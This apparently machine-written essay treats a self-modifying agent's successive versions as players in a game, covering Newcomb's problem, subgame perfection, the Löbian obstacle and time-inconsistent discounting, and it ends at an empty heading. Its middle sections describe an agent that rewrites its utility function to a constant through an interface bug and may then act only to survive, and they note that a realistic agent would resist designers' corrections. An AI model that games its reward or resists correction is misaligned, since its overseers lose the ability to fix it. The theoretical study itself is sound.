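# Agent self-modification as a game between an agent's successive versions

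## Stages of an agent, games and causal expected utility

An agent self-modifies when it changes the decision rule, goals or abilities that will govern its later behavior. Humans can do this only crudely, since nobody yet knows how to rewire a brain at will. A computer program can do it more easily because its decision rule is text, which it can rewrite if it can open it. One way to study such an agent is to treat its successive versions as separate players in a game, each choosing based on what the later ones will do. This approach draws on game theory, which studies choices that depend on other agents' choices, and decision theory, which studies what it is rational to do given one's beliefs and wants.

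If a program works through a queue of tasks and may edit its own source code before each one, we would ordinarily call it a single agent that persists through the queue and sometimes changes itself. We can also treat each version of the program as a separate agent, which handles one task and chooses the agent that will handle the next. A version that edits nothing still makes this choice, because it hands over to an exact copy of itself.

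A *stage* is one version of the agent, treated as a separate player. The *successor* is the stage that acts next, whether it runs the same code, edited code or code written from scratch. The *intrapersonal game* is the game the stages play with one another.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this row of agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each time step t the agent chooses an act aₜ = (wₜ, pₜ₊₁), where wₜ is what it does in the world and pₜ₊₁ names the policy that will choose the next act. A policy is a function from everything that has happened so far to the next act. The policy that the designer installed is therefore guaranteed to pick only the first act, which names the policy that picks the second. An agent that leaves itself alone is a policy that names itself at every step. The model uses names because the agent cannot have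 every possible policy as an option. If every policy could appear inside an act, there would have to be more policies than there are, by Cantor's argument that a set always has more subsets than members. When the names are computer programs, the agent cannot choose policies that no program computes.

This definition of self-modification covers both deliberate and accidental changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility, modifies itself deliberately. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer modifies itself by accident, because the damage changes its future policy. An ordinary learning algorithm does not modify itself, because the rule that maps its experience to actions stays the same even as its actions change.

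Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any modification at any time, which no real machine could do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps this assumption for agents of limited rationality, on the grounds that a worst-case result for an agent with every option also holds for agents with fewer. That reasoning is sound for limits on harm, but it doesn't support the claim that an agent would get out of trouble by modifying itself, since a real agent may be unable to make the modification it needs.

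### Equilibrium and efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, the acts available to each, and a utility for each player in each outcome. A utility is a number that is higher the more the player wants the outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, a player compares *expected* utilities, which are averages of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies an act for every situation in which the player might have to move.

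The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cannot communicate each cooperate (C) or defect (D). These are the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the game, with the row player's utility first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, it could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1). An outcome is *Pareto-inefficient* when another available outcome is better for some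 player and worse for none, and (1, 1) is the only such outcome in the table.

The players in the table choose without knowing each other's choices, whereas the stages of an agent move in sequence. Suppose, then, that the row player moves first and the column player sees that move before replying. The column player would like to promise to cooperate if the row player does, and a row player who believed the promise would cooperate and expect 2. But once the row player has cooperated, the column player gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. The row player reasons back from the last move, which game theorists call backward induction. It expects the column player to defect whatever it does, so it defects too.

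In games that unfold over time, Nash's condition can be too weak. Suppose the row player may also decline to play, for a payoff of 4. It declines, since the table offers 3 at most. The column player then loses nothing by planning to cooperate after any opening move, because its turn never comes, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But if its turn did come, the column player would do better to defect. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points that are never reached, so it excludes such plans. This is the natural requirement for an agent made of stages, because a stage that counts on its successor's good behaviour needs to know that the successor, once it is running, will have reason to behave that way. Unlike ordinary players, a stage can sometimes rewrite the player who moves next.

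### Two readings of "if I do this"

To compute an expected utility, an agent needs probabilities for the states of the world given each act, and "given each act" can refer either to what the act is evidence for or to what it causes. The two readings often agree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student who studies is more likely to pass, and studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. By contrast, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the result is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but doesn't cause it to.

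Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first kind of connection. The agent chooses the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best:

E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) × U(s, a)

The sum runs over the states s, and P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of s on learning that the agent does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about, and holds fixed whatever it does not cause:

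E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(s | do(a)) × U(s, a)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws the causes and effects as a graph, cuts every arrow that leads into the act, sets the act to a, and traces the effects along the remaining arrows. Anything the act does not cause keeps the probability it had. Other versions of CDT do not use graphs. David Lewis's version averages over hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on its acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

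The theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor (a part of the environment that responds to a forecast of the agent's choice) puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

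| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be money, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential calculation is then:

E[U | one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | both boxes] = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

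So an EDT agent takes one box. For the causal calculation, write m for the agent's probability that the million is already in place:

E[U | do(one box)] = m × $1,000,000

E[U | do(both boxes)] = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both lines use the same m because the choice comes after the prediction and cannot alter it. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever m is, so a CDT agent takes both. With these sums, the evidential calculation favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the two calculations can disagree without a near-perfect predictor.

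Philosophers have argued about the case ever since. The main argument for taking one box is that the people who do so end up richer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out CDT in 1978, answered that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich without making their choice rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this answer consistent with CDT but weak, because it gives evidential decision theorists no reason to change their minds.

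A program could meet copies of itself, even if predictors this good may seem remote, and with copies the prisoner's dilemma becomes a Newcomb problem. Soares and Fallenstein have two identical deterministic agents play the game in the table above, each knowing that the other is identical. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other cooperating, calculates an expected utility of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent expects the other's act to match its own, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The match need not be perfect. If the other player does the same as the agent with probability q, the evidential expected utility is 2q for cooperating and 3 − 2q for defecting, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 75%.

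Many decision theorists accept defection even here, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein object that this comparison relies on a case that cannot occur, in which one of two identical programs cooperates and the other defects. The objection is strong when the players are programs, because it is then a fact that they run the same computation, not a guess about their psychology. It does not by itself vindicate EDT, which has its own problems with acts that are evidence of good outcomes but don't cause them.

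### Several selves, and rules that would choose themselves

The idea of treating one agent as several players predates concerns about programs. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who chooses the best plan for spending a stock of goods over time but can reconsider it later. He showed that, unless they discount the future at a constant rate, the person will in general abandon the plan even if nothing unexpected happens. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and he compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides each year's income from an estate, knowing that he will die within the year and the next brother will take over. Such a person can bind their later selves or, where that is impossible, look for the best plan among those they will actually carry out. The second approach is close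 to what the row player does when it reasons back from the column player's reply. Later economists took Strotz's remark literally, modelling each period's decision-maker as a player and looking for the equilibria of the game.

In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision rule for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can ask whether a rule would choose itself. He called a rule that does so *self-recommending*. In Meacham's precise version of the test, a rule passes if, applied to the agent's present beliefs and utilities, it ranks what its followers would do across all the problems they might face among the best patterns of behaviour. Some failures don't count against the rule. For example, an agent who knows that a coin landed heads, and knows that it will forget this before it can bet, would prefer its later self to bet on heads regardless.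 Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to lose information, change what they value or depart from the rule. Even among the remaining agents, neither theory always passes. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent takes both no matter what it sees. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually gets $1,000. By EDT's own standard, a policy of taking one box no matter what would have been worth far more.

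*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats such a failure as close to disqualifying for a rule, on the view that a correct theory ought to endorse its own use. A defender of CDT can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in advance and still be irrational to take one box when the moment comes. Preparing for a problem and acting in it are different choices, and a rule may be right about both. The reply is coherent, but it assigns the two choices to different stages of the agent, so the earlier stage wants the code to take one box and the later stage wants it to take both.

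In the prisoner's dilemma, a conflict of interest explains the bad result, since each player would like to defect while the other cooperates. Newcomb's problem suggests that the stages of one agent can also produce a result they would all reject, even if they want exactly the same thing and each chooses well. Suppose that one stage exists before the predictor examines the program and a later stage picks the boxes, and that both follow CDT and care only about the agent's final wealth. The earlier stage would prefer a successor that takes one box, because the code it leaves behind causes the prediction. If it can't edit that code, the later stage takes both boxes and probably finds only $1,000. The later stage has made no mistake by CDT's standard, though it would have liked the million as much as the earlier stage would.

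## The game among an agent's stages and when its outcome is efficient

One can locate the fault in the two-stage version of Newcomb's problem by working out the conditions under which stages with a common goal always do well, then checking which of those conditions it fails to meet. This requires defining the game more precisely.

The intrapersonal game has one player for each stage, numbered from 1 to a last stage T. A *history* h is the complete record of what earlier stages did and observed. The stage that moves at h chooses an act a = (w, p), where w is what it does in the world and p is what it does, if anything, to its successor. The world then returns an observation e with probability P(e | h, a), and the next stage moves at the longer history (h, a, e).

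Each stage t has a utility function Uₜ over complete histories, so it can care about what happens after its turn. It also has beliefs about its successors, which assign a probability to each act a later stage might choose at each possible future history. These beliefs come from a 2026 post, *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, which represents an agent as a series of functions from histories to choices, one for each moment, and gives each stage a probability distribution over the functions that may follow it. A stage in the model of Everitt and colleagues needs no such beliefs, because its own act specifies which policy acts next.

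The strategies of all the stages together make up a policy for the whole agent. The expected utility of act a for stage t is

EUₜ(a | h) = Σ P(z | h, a) × Uₜ(z)

where z runs over the complete histories that could follow, and the probability of each z combines the chances of the observations with the stage's beliefs about its successors.

Nash's condition is too weak even for stages with no conflict of interest. Suppose two stages both want to maximize the agent's payoff. Stage 1 can take a payoff of 1, which ends the game, or pass. If it passes, stage 2 picks a payoff of 0 or 2.

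| | Stage 2 would pick 0 | Stage 2 would pick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1 takes** | 1 | 1 |
| **Stage 1 passes** | 0 | 2 |

In one Nash equilibrium, worth 1, stage 1 takes because stage 2 would pick 0. Stage 1 would get 0 by passing, and stage 2 can't gain by changing its choice because it never moves. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because stage 2 would do better by picking 2 if its turn came. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, stage 1 passes and stage 2 picks 2.

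This kind of distrust also gives a stage a reason to edit its successor. If stage 1 expects stage 2 to pick 0, it would like to install code that picks 2, and then pass. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one stage as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are possible, since a stage may trust its successor only because every available edit is worse.

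### Four conditions for an efficient outcome

The agent avoids inefficient outcomes if the following hold:

1. All stages share one utility function over complete histories.
2. Each stage remembers the whole history up to its turn, and so knows which stage it is.
3. Each stage correctly predicts what its successors would do at every history that could follow, including histories it does not expect to reach.
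4. The world responds only to acts. The probability of each observation depends on what the stages have done in the world and observed so far. It does not depend on the code they run, on a forecast of their choices, or on what they would have done in other circumstances.

When all four conditions hold, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is *ex ante optimal*, meaning that no complete plan has a higher expected utility as judged before the first choice. With a single utility function, this also makes it Pareto-efficient. Subgame-perfect equilibrium already includes the third condition, because each strategy is a best reply to what the successors would actually do. The condition is listed separately because a real stage can be wrong about its successors.

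The proof is by backward induction. Write V*(h) for the highest expected utility that any plan can achieve from history h onward, and leave edits aside for the moment. The last stage has no successors, so at each history it picks the act with the highest expected utility and achieves V*(h). The stage before it has the same utility function, and knows that the last stage will remember what happened and choose well. It therefore values an act a at

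Σ P(e | h, a) × V*(h, a, e)

where the sum runs over the observations e. The best plan from h consists of some first act followed by the best continuation after each observation, so the highest value this sum can take is V*(h). The stage achieves it by choosing the corresponding act. The same step then applies to the stage before, and so on back to stage 1, which achieves the best value available to the agent at the start.

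The fourth condition allows the proof to treat one history at a time. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of finding the million depends on what the agent would do once the boxes are in front of it. The best act at that point, with the contents held fixed, is then no longer part of the best plan for the whole problem.

An edit that creates no new ability cannot achieve more than V*(h), which a stage already gets by leaving its successor alone. The unedited successor could have taken any action the edited one would take, and the world responds only to actions, not to the code that produces them. An edit that does create an ability, such as a faster search routine, is another action that the best plan may include, and a stage will make it when it is worth making.

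If a successor is indifferent between two acts, the stage before it is too, so it doesn't matter which one the successor picks. But when players have different interests, an indifferent player's choice can cause a large gain or loss for another player.

An agent's stages can settle on an inefficient outcome when later stages don't remember what earlier ones did. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the press, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. If the second stage remembered the first press, it would match it, so the first stage would press green. Without the memory, each stage must rely on what it expects the other to do. If both expect red, red is the best reply for both, and the agent gets $5. This equilibrium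 is even subgame perfect, because the second stage never knows which press it is replying to.

An agent that may run forever has no last stage, so backward induction has no starting point. The result still holds if distant steps matter little enough. Everitt and colleagues let each step contribute a utility between 0 and 1 and multiply the contribution of step t by γᵗ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The steps from t onward can then change the total by at most γᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ), which approaches zero as t grows.

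Under this kind of discounting, no plan beats a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If one did, then some plan that departs from the equilibrium for only finitely many steps would beat it too, because steps far enough in the future hardly count. At the last departure, a single stage deviates while all its successors follow the equilibrium, and in a subgame-perfect equilibrium no stage gains by doing that. The last departure can therefore be undone without loss, then the one before it, until only the equilibrium is left, so the plan could not have beaten the equilibrium.

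Some such assumption is necessary. Suppose an agent earns 1 if infinitely many of its stages work and 0 otherwise. If every stage idles, no stage can gain by working, because one more working stage never makes the number infinite. All stages idling is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a payoff of 0, even though the agent would earn 1 if every stage worked.

### Stages that distrust their successors

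*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* is about stages that do badly even though they share a reward. In one everyday example, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working and would get more done if he slept properly. He stays up late because he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would work hard even after a good night's sleep. The post contrasts him with Charlie, who also stays up late, but because none of her daily selves is willing to take a night off. Charlie's problem looks like a conflict of interest between stages, whereas Dean's comes from his belief about a later stage.

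The post calls an agent *locally rational* if, at the history the agent actually produces, no stage could raise its expected reward by choosing differently while the other stages stay as they are. This is Nash's condition applied to stages. The post then constructs a locally rational agent that gets less reward than it could. Each of its stages sticks to a poor routine because it correctly predicts that its successors would punish any departure forever.

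The following numbers are a reconstruction for illustration, not the post's own. Each stage picks 0, 1 or 2, and the agent's reward is the sum of the picks with a discount factor of 0.9. The policy is to pick 1 as long as every earlier stage has picked 1, and to pick 0 forever after any departure. A stage that follows the policy expects

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

A stage that picks 2 gets 2 now and nothing afterwards, so it does better by conforming. Every stage correctly predicts what its successors will do, yet the agent collects 10 when it could have had 20 by always picking 2. The same thing happens for any discount factor γ above one half, because conforming is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 2.

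The policy is not subgame perfect. If one stage picks 2, the policy requires the next stage to pick 0, and that stage expects all its successors to pick 0 whatever it does. It gets 0 if it carries out the punishment and 2 if it picks 2 instead, so it would rather not punish. A group of separate people can sometimes sustain a punishment that harms the punisher by rewarding those who carry it out, but stages that share one reward cannot, because the punisher loses whatever the agent loses. By the argument for agents without a last stage, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game is to pick 2 every time.

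Self-modification would break the trap even without the stronger test. Suppose a stage can pick 2 and install a successor that always picks 2 and hands over to a copy of itself. The stage can then expect 20 by doing so, and the bad policy is no longer a Nash equilibrium. With these numbers, the policy remains an equilibrium only if edits are unavailable or a stage can fix the choices of at most its next five successors. Picking 2 and making five successors do the same is worth about 9.4, less than the 10 from conforming, while fixing a sixth successor's choice raises the total to about 10.4.

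The post raises the problem of non-credible threats but does not accept subgame perfection as the solution. It objects that people do carry out punishments that no longer benefit them, out of vengefulness or through institutions such as prisons, and suggests that an agent's self-model might determine which of its threats are credible. This is a fair description of people, and would be of a program whose code contained the punishment. However, a stage that carries out the punishment is not choosing the best act by the shared reward. Such an agent can get stuck, but it is not a counterexample to the benchmark, which concerns stages that choose well at every history.

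Dean's case illustrates a more durable kind of self-distrust. If he is wrong about tomorrow's Dean, he will never find out, because he never gives tomorrow's Dean a good night's sleep. Similarly, a stage 1 that takes the payoff of 1 never learns that stage 2 would have picked 2. Its beliefs are consistent with everything that happens, even though they are false about what would have happened if it had declined the payoff. The third condition therefore covers histories that a stage does not expect to reach.

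Some apparent cases of self-distrust also involve different preferences between stages. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes someone with a crippling fear of poisoned food, to whom testing the present meal always seems worthwhile. Over a lifetime, however, the burden of testing outweighs its benefit. The person would most like to test this meal and no later ones, but doing so would destroy their credibility with their future self, so the only equilibria are always testing and never testing. Because each stage gives special weight to its own meal, the stages do not share a utility function, and the benchmark does not apply.

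### Three ways to value a self-modification

In the benchmark, an agent's stages judge the future by a common standard and foresee what their edits will do, but a designer could easily build an agent whose stages do neither. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas an agent might use to value an act, including the edit that comes with it. Let uₜ be the utility function in force when the agent chooses, uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ the utility function and policy the act puts in place for the next step, and π the policy the agent is evaluating. Write h′ for the history after the act and the next observation, and V for the value the same formula gives to later steps.

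Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever edits it makes. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the policy it installs will make the later choices. Everitt and colleagues judge all three agents by applying the original utility function to what actually happens.

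Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Submitting this command is optimal for the hedonistic agent, because utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a function that always returns 1 gives the maximum total, 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues prove that such an edit is optimal in any environment and after any history. After the edit, the agent has no reason to play good chess. They suggest that in the worst case it would act only to survive and keep receiving its reward, and might be hard to stop.

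The ignorant agent doesn't seek such an edit but has no reason to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident. If two policies differ only in one edit, the ignorant formula gives them the same value, because it leaves out how the edit affects later choices. An agent with an accurate model of its own hardware is still ignorant in this sense if the formula it maximises does not use that model.

The realistic agent declines the command because its present utility function rewards winning, and it foresees that a successor with a constant utility function would be indifferent to winning and so would win fewer games. The general theorem is that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then at every later step, whatever the agent has observed, its policy at that step picks an act as good by the original utility function as the one the first policy would have picked.

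The proof is again by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally up to some step, and at this step it installs a policy that would act worse than the original after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original, and an agent that chooses optimally would not install it.

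Of the four conditions, the hedonistic agent fails the one requiring a shared utility function, because each stage judges the future by a function that it can choose for its successors. The ignorant agent fails the one requiring correct predictions, because it mispredicts its successors. The realistic agent meets both, and Everitt and colleagues assume a form of the fourth condition, that observations and utilities do not depend on the edits themselves. They also prove that any self-modifying policy has the same realistic value as an ordinary policy that takes the same acts in the world without edits. The same idea makes edits unnecessary in the benchmark.

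They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its formula is just the measure of performance written out step by step. The theorem also shows that every optimal policy is harmless, however the agent breaks ties. In 2012 Bill Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy makes no modifications. His result offers little protection because it also holds for the ignorant agent, which may modify itself disastrously while calculating that it loses nothing.

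The theorem is weaker than subgame perfection in that it covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A realistic agent may install a successor that would behave badly in a situation the agent has arranged never to enter. This does no harm unless an accidental act takes the agent into that situation.

Self-modification is also harmless only as judged by the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and want to correct it, the realistic agent will resist. If exploring the environment lowers expected utility, the agent may turn itself into one that does not explore. The model assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions modify it and how, which a real agent would have to learn.

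### Successors that a stage cannot verify

It is hard for a stage to predict its successor correctly when the successor is more capable. The stage cannot work through every decision the successor will face, and if it could, it would have little need for the successor. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, for instance because the successor reasons soundly towards the right goal. A result in mathematical logic rules out even this kind of trust for an agent that acts only on proof.

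Suppose that stage 1 uses a formal system S, a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic, and builds a successor only if S proves that doing so will achieve a goal G. The successor also uses S, and takes an act b only if it finds a proof in S that b achieves G. Stage 1 would argue that the successor acts only on proofs, that whatever S proves is true, and that the successor's acts will therefore achieve G. The second step requires S to prove that whatever S proves is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), if S proves "if S proves X, then X", then S proves X. If S proved this conditional for every statement X, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

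For example, let X be "0 = 1". If S proved "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would in effect prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't do that.

Stage 1 can still trust a successor with a weaker system, if S is strong enough to prove that system sound. But the successor faces the same limit with the stage after it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that if each agent in a sequence proves that building the next achieves the goal, the agents must use successively weaker theories. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. It applies even if the agent changes nothing, since an exact copy is an equally strong successor. The stage may therefore fail to approve an entirely reliable copy only because it cannot prove that the copy is reliable.

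*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways around this for a machine that considers rewriting its own code. The first is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which in practice could mean restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. This is safe but gives up most of the benefit of a more capable successor. The second is to replace the claim that everything the successor proves is true with a weaker notion of what an agent may assert.

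A similar problem affects the usual models of what players know. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) considers agents that believe whatever follows from their beliefs by simple inference, believe that they hold those beliefs, and believe every theorem of the logic. If such an agent can also form sentences that refer to its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies, and several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent. Most models of agents in game theory build on one of these logics, so it is hard to assume that stages know everything about one another's reasoning. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

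How much the obstacle matters depends on whether an agent needs proof before it acts. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem do not maximise utility, and that AI research had moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent that maximises expected utility can act on a 99% probability that its successor will choose well. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but this alone did not show that such an agent would leave its successors unmodified.

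Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that it would. Their agents judge each act by its expected utility under the beliefs they held before learning anything. The simplest useful version makes two assumptions. The first is fairness, which means that utility depends only on the agent's effective behaviour, or what it does when every edit is replaced with the acts that the edit forces. This is weaker than the fourth condition because it allows a predictor to respond to what the agent would do, as long as the predictor ignores how the code arrives at it. The second assumption rules out coordination traps such as pressing red twice. Under both assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

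Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because the second assumption nearly amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They want trust that does not require a stage to foresee which acts its successor will choose. In their improved theorem, the agent knows only that its successor will pick the best act by the same rule, but it must still estimate how good that act will be as accurately as if it knew which one it was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

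A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that requirement. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, the error carries through the proof without growing, so no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. Small errors about successors therefore create only small incentives to edit them. The incentive disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for every later choice that an edit could change. Demski and colleagues doubt that learning can achieve this for permanent edits, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of such an edit in finite time.

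## Stages with different preferences

Stages that remember everything and predict one another correctly can still do badly if each has its own utility function. They are then prone to *time inconsistency*, where a later stage prefers to depart from the plan an earlier stage thought best. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example. Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather take $100 at once than wait a day for $110. Their preference can reverse without their learning anything new, because they give extra weight to immediate rewards and the $100 is now immediate.

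Strotz described three ways to respond to a conflict with one's later selves: bind them, plan around them, or overlook the conflict. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) defines all three formally. At each stage, a *naive* agent takes the first step of the plan that looks best at that moment, although the next stage will choose a different plan. A *precommitter* binds itself at the start to the plan that looks best then. A *sophisticated* agent cannot bind its successors, so each stage allows for what later stages will do, and the resulting strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

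In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold compares the responses using an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday must stay at home on one of the next four Saturdays to write a report. The four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, but each Saturday's stage counts its own film double. On the first Saturday, a naive person values tonight's film at 6 and next week's at 5, so they go out and plan to write the report next week. The next week they compare 10 with 8 and go out again. The week after that they compare 16 with 13 and go out once more, so they have to write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best film.

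A precommitter writes the report on the first Saturday and misses a film worth only 3. A sophisticated person reasons back from the end. The third stage would go out and leave the report to the fourth. The second stage foresees this, and would rather miss its own film, which it counts as a loss of 10, than have the fourth stage miss one worth 13. The first stage can therefore go out and leave the report to the second, which misses the film worth 5.

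Sophistication can also backfire. Suppose the person has a ticket for only one of the four films. A naive person waits for two weeks, expecting to see the last film, but gives in on the third Saturday, when that night's film counts as 16 and the last film as 13. If the person is sophisticated, the second stage foresees that the third will give in. It expects only 8 from waiting, so it would take its own film, which counts as 10. The first stage therefore compares 6 for its own film with 5 for waiting, and uses the ticket on the worst film. He and Zhou cite a result of this kind when they warn that a naive strategy is not necessarily worse in the long run. They also doubt that it makes sense to rank the three responses, since the stages have no common standard.

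### Discounting that later stages will accept

Lattimore and Hutter worked out which ways of discounting avoid the conflict altogether. They let every stage have its own weights. Write d(k, t) for the weight that stage k gives to a reward at time t. Stage k then values a sequence of rewards r at

Σ d(k, t) × r(t)

where the sum runs over times t from k onward. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, its later stages still agree with stage 1's plan. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this is so exactly when, for each stage k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

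d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

Multiplying all of a stage's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its ranking of plans, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose two stages weigh two future times in different ratios. For example, stage 1 might give time 10 twice the weight of time 11, while stage 5 gives it three times the weight. Given a choice between a reward of 0.4 at time 10 and a reward of 1 at time 11, stage 1 prefers the later reward and stage 5 the earlier one. Whenever the ratios differ, the two stages disagree on some choice like this.

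Strotz's result about constant discount rates is a special case of the general theorem. If an agent's weights depend only on how far away a reward is, stage 1 gives time t the weight f(t − 1) and stage 2 gives it f(t − 2). For time consistency, the ratio of these weights must be the same for every t, so f must shrink by the same fraction at each step, which is geometric discounting. The general theorem also allows stage 1 to have weights of any shape, as long as later stages attach them to the same dates. For example, an agent that cares equally about every reward up to some fixed date, and not at all about later ones, is time-consistent, but one that always cares about only the next ten steps is not, because the last date it cares about moves forward with each step.

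A moving horizon can lead an agent to put off a reward forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can stop at any step t for a reward of t/(t + 1). It gives equal weight to the present reward and the next one and ignores the rest. At the first step it could stop for 1/2, but it prefers to stop at the second step for 2/3. At the second step it prefers to wait for 3/4. A naive agent never stops, so it receives nothing. Programs that play board games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

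A sophisticated agent does stop. Each stage waits if it expects its successor to stop, and stops if it expects its successor to wait. This gives exactly two subgame-perfect policies, one that stops at odd steps and one that stops at even steps. The first yields 1/2 and the second 2/3. Stage 1 prefers the second, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it could choose that policy because it moves first. But they regard choosing between several equilibria as an unsolved problem in general, and as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent discounting.

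They also proved that a subgame-perfect policy exists if the agent has finitely many acts and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of the remaining rewards approaches zero over time. The proof cuts the game off after n steps, solves it by backward induction, and then lets n grow. Because each history offers only finitely many acts, some sequence of these solutions agrees on longer and longer histories. The limit of that sequence is an equilibrium of the endless game, since rewards in the distant future add almost nothing to the expected value.

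Such a policy need not maximise any single discounted sum. Suppose stage 1 weights the first three rewards by 2, 1 and 2, and stage 2 weights the second and third by 3 and 1. Stage 1 can take rewards of (4, 0, 0), worth 8 to it, or pass. If it passes, stage 2 chooses between (1, 3, 0), worth 5 to stage 1, and (1, 1, 3), worth 9. Stage 2 values the remaining rewards at 9 and 6, so it would pick (1, 3, 0), and stage 1 therefore takes its 8. If the 3 in (1, 3, 0) were 1 instead, stage 2 would pick (1, 1, 3), so stage 1 would pass. Both (4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 3) are available in each case, but the agent ends up with (1, 1, 3) only when stage 1 can rely on stage 2 to pick it.

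### Finding an equilibrium by computation

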